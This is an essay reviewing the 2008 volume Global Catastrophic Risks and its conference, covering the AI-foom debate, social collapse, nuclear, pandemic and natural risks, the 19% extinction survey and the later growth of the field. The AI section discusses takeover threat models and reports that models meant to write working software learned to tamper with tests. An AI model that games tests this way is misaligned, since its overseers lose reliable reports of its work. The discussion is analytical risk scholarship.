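In a philosophical failure, programmers build the AI they intended, but it is the wrong thing to build. An idealist of the late nineteenth century might have programmed an AI to bring about communism, expecting shorter hours and happier workers. The AI might impose communism even after finding evidence that it did not have these effects, because the programmer had made communism the goal instead of the benefits he expected from it.

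The title includes "positive" as well as "negative" because a Friendly AI could help to deal with every other danger in the book. Reason reported that Yudkowsky called AI a "global catastrophic opportunity" in his lecture and said that neither money nor regulation offered an easy solution. He mainly recommended more mathematical research on Friendly AI. Bailey thought this somewhat self-serving, since Yudkowsky's institute did that research.

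### Hanson's objection, and how the argument has aged

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote the chapter on social collapse, disputed the claim about speed in blog posts in November and December 2008. The posts and Yudkowsky's replies make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one AI's ability.

Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that a single AI might go from unimportant to ruling the world in about a week. He estimated that this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, far more than nearly any specialist in AI or economic growth would expect. He argued that economies are already full of things that speed each other up, and that the usual result is steady exponential growth. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build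 better tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of a mouse and showed an early form of hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which only a large community can supply.

Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected an AI to take some years to reach the critical point, improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology, and grow further afterward. He also saw no reason for progress to slow at the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws, and correcting them might speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson replied that a person can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

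Hanson is right that a list of flaws does not show how quickly anyone could fix them. But Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, needed people to use them and could not design better versions of themselves. A machine that does research itself would remove that limit, so the history of earlier tools is a weaker guide than Hanson supposed.

About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's incidental predictions with events and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and right that AI would come before simulations of scanned human brains. He was wrong to expect that AI projects would have incompatible designs and so could not easily use each other's improvements. Most of the field settled on neural networks, largely of one type, the transformer. His biggest mistake was about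 computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's, but powerful AI came from training large neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Yudkowsky's chapter contains the same mistake. He compares early faith in neural networks to alchemy and doubts that large computers are the key to AI. He also says that nobody could control the raw materials, because computers are everywhere. Training the strongest models now takes data centres full of scarce chips, which governments can find and restrict. He declines to argue for limits on supercomputers in the chapter, but by 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares were calling for international controls on large collections of AI chips.

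Yudkowsky was more perceptive about how little the builders would understand. In one of the routes to disaster he describes, researchers pile up methods that work, without knowing why, and trust the result to be friendly. This is the central complaint of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in *India's World* summarises the complaint as being that engineers adjust trillions of numbers until a system produces useful output, and nobody knows what happens inside. That is a little too strong, since researchers can now trace parts of what a network does, but they cannot yet read off its goals. The tank story, true or not, is also still relevant, because developers have seen models that were supposed to write working software learn to tamper with the tests instead. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI would not do what its makers meant unless they managed to build that in, which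 he called a major technical challenge. Language models are now good at working out what people mean by an instruction, but it is uncertain whether they will always act on it.

Most researchers still do not accept the sudden leap. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, many of them think AI could take over the world, but they are much less convinced that one system will rapidly outgrow everyone else. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, forecasts several competing AIs becoming more capable over years. Yudkowsky has become gloomier. In the chapter he thought it likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would solve it in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his post of April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which says it is obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem".

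### Social collapse and the case for refuges

Hanson's chapter is about what follows a disaster. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) fears that societies can fall the way a person who slips on the stairs may fall down the whole flight. He defines social collapse as a loss of productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. Electricity, water, transport and food supply depend on one another, so a long failure in one can bring down the rest. Trust can fail too. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his life. Other people then expect thieves to go unpunished and stop investing in anything a thief could take.

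To judge how large disasters might get, Hanson uses a power law. The chance, within a short period, of an event whose severity S is greater than some level s is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k is a constant (unrelated to Fermi's) that reflects how common such events are, and the exponent α determines how fast they become rarer as they get bigger. If severity is measured in deaths, events twice as big are 2^α times rarer but kill twice as many people. Each doubling in the size range therefore adds 2^(1 − α) times as many expected deaths as the doubling before. If α is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and small events cause most of the deaths, whereas the largest events cause most of them if α is below 1.

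Hanson reports an exponent of 0.41 for deaths in both wars and earthquakes. A war that kills at least twice a given number of people is therefore about three-quarters as likely as one that kills at least that number, and each doubling in size adds about 50% more expected deaths than the last. If the pattern held up to wars that killed everyone, those that killed less than 1% of humanity would account for less than a tenth of expected war deaths. Terrorist attacks have an exponent of 1.4, so the largest ones account for a much smaller share of expected deaths.

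Hanson acknowledges that nobody has data on events of that size and that other statisticians dispute the power law. The law must fail for earthquakes above some size, because faults have a limited length and no earthquake can shake every continent. The deadliest earthquake on record, in China in 1556, killed about 830,000 people. Wars have no such obvious limit, at least since the invention of nuclear weapons.

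Whether anyone survives the very largest events depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand them. If they hardly differ, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people would kill everybody, and Hanson's curve for wars gives roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of this each year. For the case where people differ a great deal, he suggests

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where D is the number of deaths and T is the population. A disaster with a severity equal to the whole population would then kill half of it, and far stronger ones would still leave a few people alive. The yearly chance of ending up with fewer than 100 survivors falls to one in 500,000. The two results differ by a factor of 500 because of an assumption that nobody has tested, so neither is much use as a forecast.

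Hanson argues that the value of refuges depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If they hardly differ, refuges are nearly pointless, because almost no disaster would stop just short of killing everyone. If they differ a lot, a few extra survivors could decide whether the species continues. Groups of about 70 people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas, so Hanson assumes that 100 people living near one another would be enough, and that their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, where desperate outsiders could not loot them. He would recruit real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers rather than fill the rooms with computers, since 100 people cannot run an industrial economy, and he would rotate the recruits so that they kept up their skills.

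Someone who bets on the end of the world cannot collect if they win. The tickets that Hanson proposed at the conference would solve this problem, because a place in a refuge is most valuable when disaster strikes. The complaint that tickets would shut people out is more serious than the listener's objection to gambling on mass death, since people buy life insurance without wishing to die. Subsistence farmers are unlikely to outbid millionaires, so an open market would fill the refuge with people Hanson considers the wrong ones in his own chapter. That chapter also gives a reason to doubt that the tickets would work. If people stop keeping agreements once they no longer expect a future together, the guards at the door might not honour a ticket.

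### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

Joseph Cirincione, who led a foundation that works to reduce nuclear weapons, argued that the chance of a global nuclear war was small but real, largely because one could start by mistake. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American attack, and President Yeltsin had to decide whether to strike back. Cirincione counted 26,000 warheads in the world in 2008, many fewer than in 1995. There are now about 12,000, but his hopes for disarmament have not come true. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons ran only to February 2026, and China has been building up its arsenal.

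Estimates of the harm from a war between India and Pakistan have grown. In the *Lecture Abstracts*, Cirincione estimated 31 million casualties in the region. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from such a war could cause a famine that would kill more than two billion people.

Gary Ackerman and William Potter thought few terrorists wanted nuclear weapons. Ackerman said that al-Qaeda had made ten attempts to get nuclear material and that swindlers had cheated it several times. He also cited one expert's estimate of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. That period ended in 2018 without an attack. This is only mild evidence against the estimate, because a decade without an attack would be only about twice as likely if the chance had been 1%. According to Baum, the chapter also raises the worse possibility that terrorists might trick one country into launching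 a nuclear war against another.

### Pandemics and biotechnology

The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote the chapter on pandemics. In Baum's summary, Kilbourne expected global travel and drug resistance to make them worse, and vaccines and public health services to make them milder. Covid-19 bore out the points about travel and vaccines, since air travel spread the virus within weeks and the first vaccines were in use within a year. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which makes the pandemic a global catastrophe by the editors' measure.

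John Oxford was wrong to tell the conference that influenza was a better guide than SARS, because Covid-19 came from a close relative of the SARS virus. But he was right that the next virus might escape quarantine, since people spread Covid-19 before they felt ill. The pandemic was also a modest test of Hanson's fears of a general collapse. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and recovered the following year, so a disaster can kill more than 10 million people without causing such a collapse.

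Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, who were concerned with deliberate attacks, argued that biological weapons can be easier to make than nuclear ones and harder to detect, and that they can spread from person to person. Nouri said in his lecture that the 1918 influenza had killed 50 million people and that research was putting powerful methods within reach of small groups. But he thought automation and centralisation would also create places to apply safeguards. One such safeguard came in 2009, when companies that make DNA to order formed a group to screen customers and orders, although a voluntary scheme leaves gaps. Covid-19 is not much of a test of their argument about attacks, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it began with infected animals or a laboratory accident, and neither would be an attack.

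### Molecular manufacturing and lasting totalitarianism

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder imagined desktop factories, each using trillions of tiny machines, that could turn simple raw materials into almost any product. They feared that these factories would make weapons far more powerful than existing ones, and that rival states would have a strong reason to strike first. They also warned of an arms race, mass unemployment and world dictatorship, which people still fear but now usually associate with AI. They expected the technology within a couple of decades, but eighteen years later nobody has built such a factory or seems close to doing so.

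In his chapter, Bryan Caplan considers whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. Past regimes weakened when less committed leaders took over and when their subjects could see that people abroad lived better. A world government would leave no foreign countries for comparison, and new technology might keep less committed leaders from taking over. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and cut it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He admitted that these figures are guesses. The United Nations has gained one member since 2008, so the world has moved no closer to the single government that worried him most.

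### Natural hazards and climate change

Michael Rampino wrote about supervolcanoes, and William Napier about comets and asteroids. Baum estimates that such disasters happen about once every 50,000 years or less often, which is at most a 0.2% chance per century. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated that the largest eruptions are more frequent, occurring about every 17,000 years on average, though with a wide margin of error. The danger from asteroids has become more manageable. NASA set up an office for planetary defence in 2016, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Napier was more worried about comets, including debris that he believed the Earth meets every 2,600 to 2,800 years, and cataloguing asteroids does little to establish how serious that danger is.

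Arnon Dar wrote about exploding stars and bursts of gamma radiation. Baum puts the rate of dangerous events of this kind at less than one in 100 million years. Adams looked further ahead, to the decay of matter in about 10⁴⁰ years. Christopher Wills, who wrote on evolution, argued in his lecture that natural selection often favours rare types, which keeps species diverse and may help ecosystems recover from a catastrophe.

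David Frame and Myles Allen concluded that climate change was unlikely to become a global catastrophe soon, that there was too much uncertainty to rule it out, and that alarmism did not help. Much of the uncertainty was about how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C. Both the worst and the mildest outcomes therefore look less probable than they did. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues disagreed with the advice about alarm, arguing that scientists had studied the most extreme scenarios too little. Their argument is compatible with Frame and Allen's estimate of the odds, because an unlikely outcome can still deserve more research.

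## The 19% survey and the growth of a research field

At the conference, Sandberg and Bostrom gave participants an informal questionnaire. They asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. They also asked for the overall chance of human extinction by then, and reported the median answer to each question.

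| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
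| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

For AI, the median is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI disaster on that scale would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. Wars since 2008 have killed more than a million people in total, which settles the question about a million deaths from war. Covid-19 has also killed more than a million, which settles the same question for natural pandemics if it had a natural origin. These outcomes provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

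Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt, and mentioned several of the biases that Yudkowsky had written about. The choice of respondents is another reason for caution, because people who attend a four-day conference on catastrophic risks probably think human extinction is more likely than most people do. The report plots every answer as a grey dot, but it does not give the number of respondents or identify which of them were experts on which risk.

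Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although they noted that some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower the median a good deal. For example, if 21 people answered a question and ten more left it blank because they thought the chance was nil, the median would move from the eleventh-lowest of the 21 answers to the sixth-lowest.

The 19% is the median answer to the separate question about extinction from any cause, so it is not a total of the other rows. If the eight disasters were independent, their medians would combine to

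1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. Even this counts some deaths twice, since a nuclear war is also a war, and so is a war fought with nanotech weapons. Part of the gap between 16% and 19% may come from dangers missing from the list. Respondents wrote in a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids, germs brought back by space probes, and threats that nobody can yet name. But medians of separate questions need not fit together at all, so the gap may mean nothing.

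The questionnaire also asked for advice to policymakers. Several respondents wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to end civilisation. Another suggestion was a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to study catastrophic risk. Respondents gave opposite advice on AI and nanotechnology, with some against funding them and others in favour of crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

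### How people used the figure

When Bostrom cited the 19% in later work, he warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general. Others were less careful. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* is a 2018 post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The post says the risks in the survey give 19% when "taken together", and quotes a Vox article that put the chance of extinction this century at 5 to 19 percent. The post's author had been telling people about 10%, but admitted that the best support for this was an informal survey from a conference ten years earlier.

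SJ Beard, a Cambridge researcher who had catalogued such estimates, replied that it is sometimes best not to put a number on these risks. Even when an estimate comes with a range, people tend to drop the range and repeat one figure. Beard's example was the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to decide how much to discount benefits to future people. Over a century that comes to 9.5%, and people have quoted that figure ever since as though Stern had tried to measure the risk.

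Beard also pointed out a problem with estimating one threat at a time. A pandemic might kill few people directly but cause a nuclear-armed state to collapse, which might then lead to nuclear war. An estimator could count this scenario under pandemics, nuclear war, both or neither. The 2008 questionnaire had the same problem.

In 2020 Michael Aird compiled a database of estimates and warned that they were probably not independent, because many of the estimators had seen one another's figures. A column of subjective quality weights gives the conference survey a 10 and *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a 1. The survey's weight seems too high. Many people's guesses are often better than one person's, but Ord explained his reasoning at length, while the survey report gives no reasons for its numbers.

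### Later estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months, including 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of discussion and were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

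*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Even the experts' figure for extinction was less than a third of the 19% from the Oxford survey.

It is hard to know which group to trust. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over eighty years, and the superforecasters have already done badly on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. They put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' extinction estimate probably rested partly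 on an expectation of slow progress, so their mistake about the Olympiad is a reason to distrust it. But that mistake doesn't show that the experts' estimate is right, since a very capable AI might still be safe.

Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is closer to the survey's. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six, with one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that Ord's overall figure is similar to the 19% and that both are subjective. He attributes the 19% to a survey of "global catastrophic risk experts", a description that fits the speakers better than the audience, which included a software executive on holiday.

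The similarity is weak evidence that either figure is right. Ord worked at FHI and had co-written one of the conference papers, so his estimate is hardly independent. He was also estimating something broader than extinction, since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. The two totals also have different components. Nanotechnology contributes as much as AI to the 2008 figures, and without the two nanotechnology rows the remaining risks would combine to about 12%. Ord gives AI twice the survey's figure and includes nanotechnology among "other" human-made risks, which he puts at one in 50 altogether.

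ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is a good guide to what researchers now think about each danger. They are most confident about the natural dangers. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of humans and their ancestors to calculate that natural hazards have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year, or less than about one in 9,500 over the survey's 92 years. Baum has cautioned that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that earlier societies were not. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone, and thinks nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly.

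There is much less agreement about AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Unlike the Oxford respondents, these researchers had not come to a meeting about catastrophes, so that kind of self-selection cannot explain their concern.

### The reception of the book

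Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the volume for the journal *Risk Analysis* and called it "an invaluable resource". He was especially glad that it covered AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. He also found it uneven, because several chapters had missing references and some were clearly more authoritative than others. He wanted a sequel on how to respond to the risks.

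Baum thought the most glaring omissions were biodiversity and methods for assessing expert opinion. One such method is Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. His complaint about methods was a good one, as the conference's own questionnaire illustrates. The 2022 tournament was much closer to what he had in mind. The case for including biodiversity is less clear. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reported in 2018 that researchers were increasingly sceptical that its loss could threaten human existence, but the book used a lower threshold, and a collapse of fisheries or pollination might well kill 10 million people.

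*Nature* also reviewed the book. Bostrom and Cirkovic quote the review's praise for "a mine of peer-reviewed information" on their web page for the book, though editors tend to quote the most favorable part of a review.

### Did the meeting help to create a field?

Sandberg (2024), who worked at FHI, calls the conference "an important milestone in building an academic community" in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and says that the book and the meeting brought a field together. He admits that his history is not unbiased. But Baum, who was not at FHI, wrote at the time that the subject was visibly "emerging as its own field of study", and he hoped a sequel would preserve the community that had formed around the book.

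Several of these people went on to build that community. Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. Rees, who wrote the foreword, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ). ÓhÉigeartaigh, until then FHI's administrator, became the centre's first executive director. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014.

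Publications also increased. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the Scopus database and found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024, with a sharp rise from about 2010. Nearly two-thirds of the publications came from authors in the United States and Britain. The counts are rough because some writers use "existential risk" for a threat to a single industry, and much of the field's work appears in reports and on forums that Scopus does not cover.

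The timing is consistent with the book having had an effect, but also with other explanations, such as new philanthropic funding for this research and the growth of effective altruism. The counts also show that researchers use "existential risk", a term Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper, more than three times as often as the phrase in the book's title.

The case against giving the meeting much credit is that it gathered people who were already writing about the subject. The paper *Existential Risks* had already proposed studying all such dangers together. The philosopher John Leslie had published *The End of the World* in 1996, Rees *Our Final Century* in 2003, and Posner *Catastrophe* in 2004. The keynote speaker, Tickell (2003), had reviewed Rees's book sceptically in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, recalling earlier forecasts of apocalypse that had not come true.

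Sundaram and Mani, who work at the Cambridge centre, do not mention the conference in their history. They credit Bostrom's paper with proposing a unified field and cite the book as the first to define "global catastrophic risk". That seems about right for the ideas, but a history based on publications tends to leave out the effects of meetings. Asterisk reports that an FHI workshop in this period brought together thinkers who had previously worked separately, including Yudkowsky. It is difficult to say how many of them would have met anyway.

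Governments have since begun to use the book's term. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planning to account for such risks. The act's examples, all of which have chapters in the 2008 book, are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate, and threats from emerging technologies. In 2023 the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. The officials involved may not have read the book, and Sundaram and Mani say that Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine did much to draw attention to these risks.

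### From ten million deaths to a tenth of humanity

Bostrom and Ćirković had offered 10 million deaths as a clear case of a global catastrophe, and later writers often treated it as the threshold. In 2016 a report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised the threshold to 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues suggested 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, because they wanted a level of loss without historical precedent. The American law sets no number and refers to "significant harm to human civilization".

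The change excludes most of the disasters on the editors' list. Sundaram and Mani point out that even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, was 5.4% of the world's population. The Second World War killed about 3%. Covid-19's death toll was at most one-fortieth of the 10% threshold. A higher threshold keeps the field focused on dangers that other specialists neglect, but it leaves researchers almost no historical cases to learn from.

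The book's scheme for grading risks also had a logical problem. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, observes that the scheme's scale of scope switches from counting people in space to counting them over time when it reaches trans-generational risks. The scale therefore has no place for a harmful mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants. Torres solves the problem by proposing separate scales for space and time.

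### Objections to the Oxford approach

Some researchers who accept that extinction is worth studying object to the way Bostrom taught people to study it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, which values turning humans into beings with longer and richer lives. The second is total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being and therefore favours creating more happy people. The third is strong longtermism, the view that in some decisions people may be obliged to choose whatever is best for the far future.

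Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. In a 2013 paper Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they fear that such high stakes could be used to excuse dangerous measures. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from what makes extinction bad, and they want the public to have more say in which risks are worth taking.

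They concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. A more practical reply is that much of this work does not depend on the three beliefs, because extinction would kill eight billion living people, which is terrible under almost any moral view. A commenter on the 2018 forum post added that this reply depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is around 10%, the cheapest ways of reducing it would be a very good way to save people who are already alive, but if it is closer to one in 100,000, the case for the work depends much more on future generations. So the moral dispute depends partly on numbers like the 19%, which nobody knows how to check.

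The criticism fits the 2008 volume less well than it fits Bostrom's own papers. The book's editors measured catastrophes in deaths and dollars, and they called the question of how much weight to give possible future people controversial. Most of the chapters on volcanoes, pandemics or nuclear terrorism can be understood without any knowledge of transhumanism.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about method applies better to the book, which gives most dangers a chapter of their own. Disaster researchers usually also ask what makes a society vulnerable. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues did this for an asteroid strike, which becomes a global catastrophe only if people cannot deflect the asteroid, dust spreads around the world, and food production fails. But the book does address vulnerability, in the editors' remarks on darkened skies and in Hanson's chapter on social collapse.

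*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) describes the field's history as three waves. The first was transhumanist, the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, and the third draws on subjects such as disaster studies. These groups are less separate than this account suggests, since Kemp, Beard and Sandberg all helped write a 2024 paper on how the workings of the global system contribute to catastrophic risk.

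### The closure of FHI

According to Sandberg, FHI had grown to about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of this remained unspent because the university's Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

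The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Its staff had invented a unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write before they could use one small grant. But Asterisk found former staff who partly blamed the institute. ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote that being uncooperative had seriously harmed it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has never explained its decision in detail, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at the institute.
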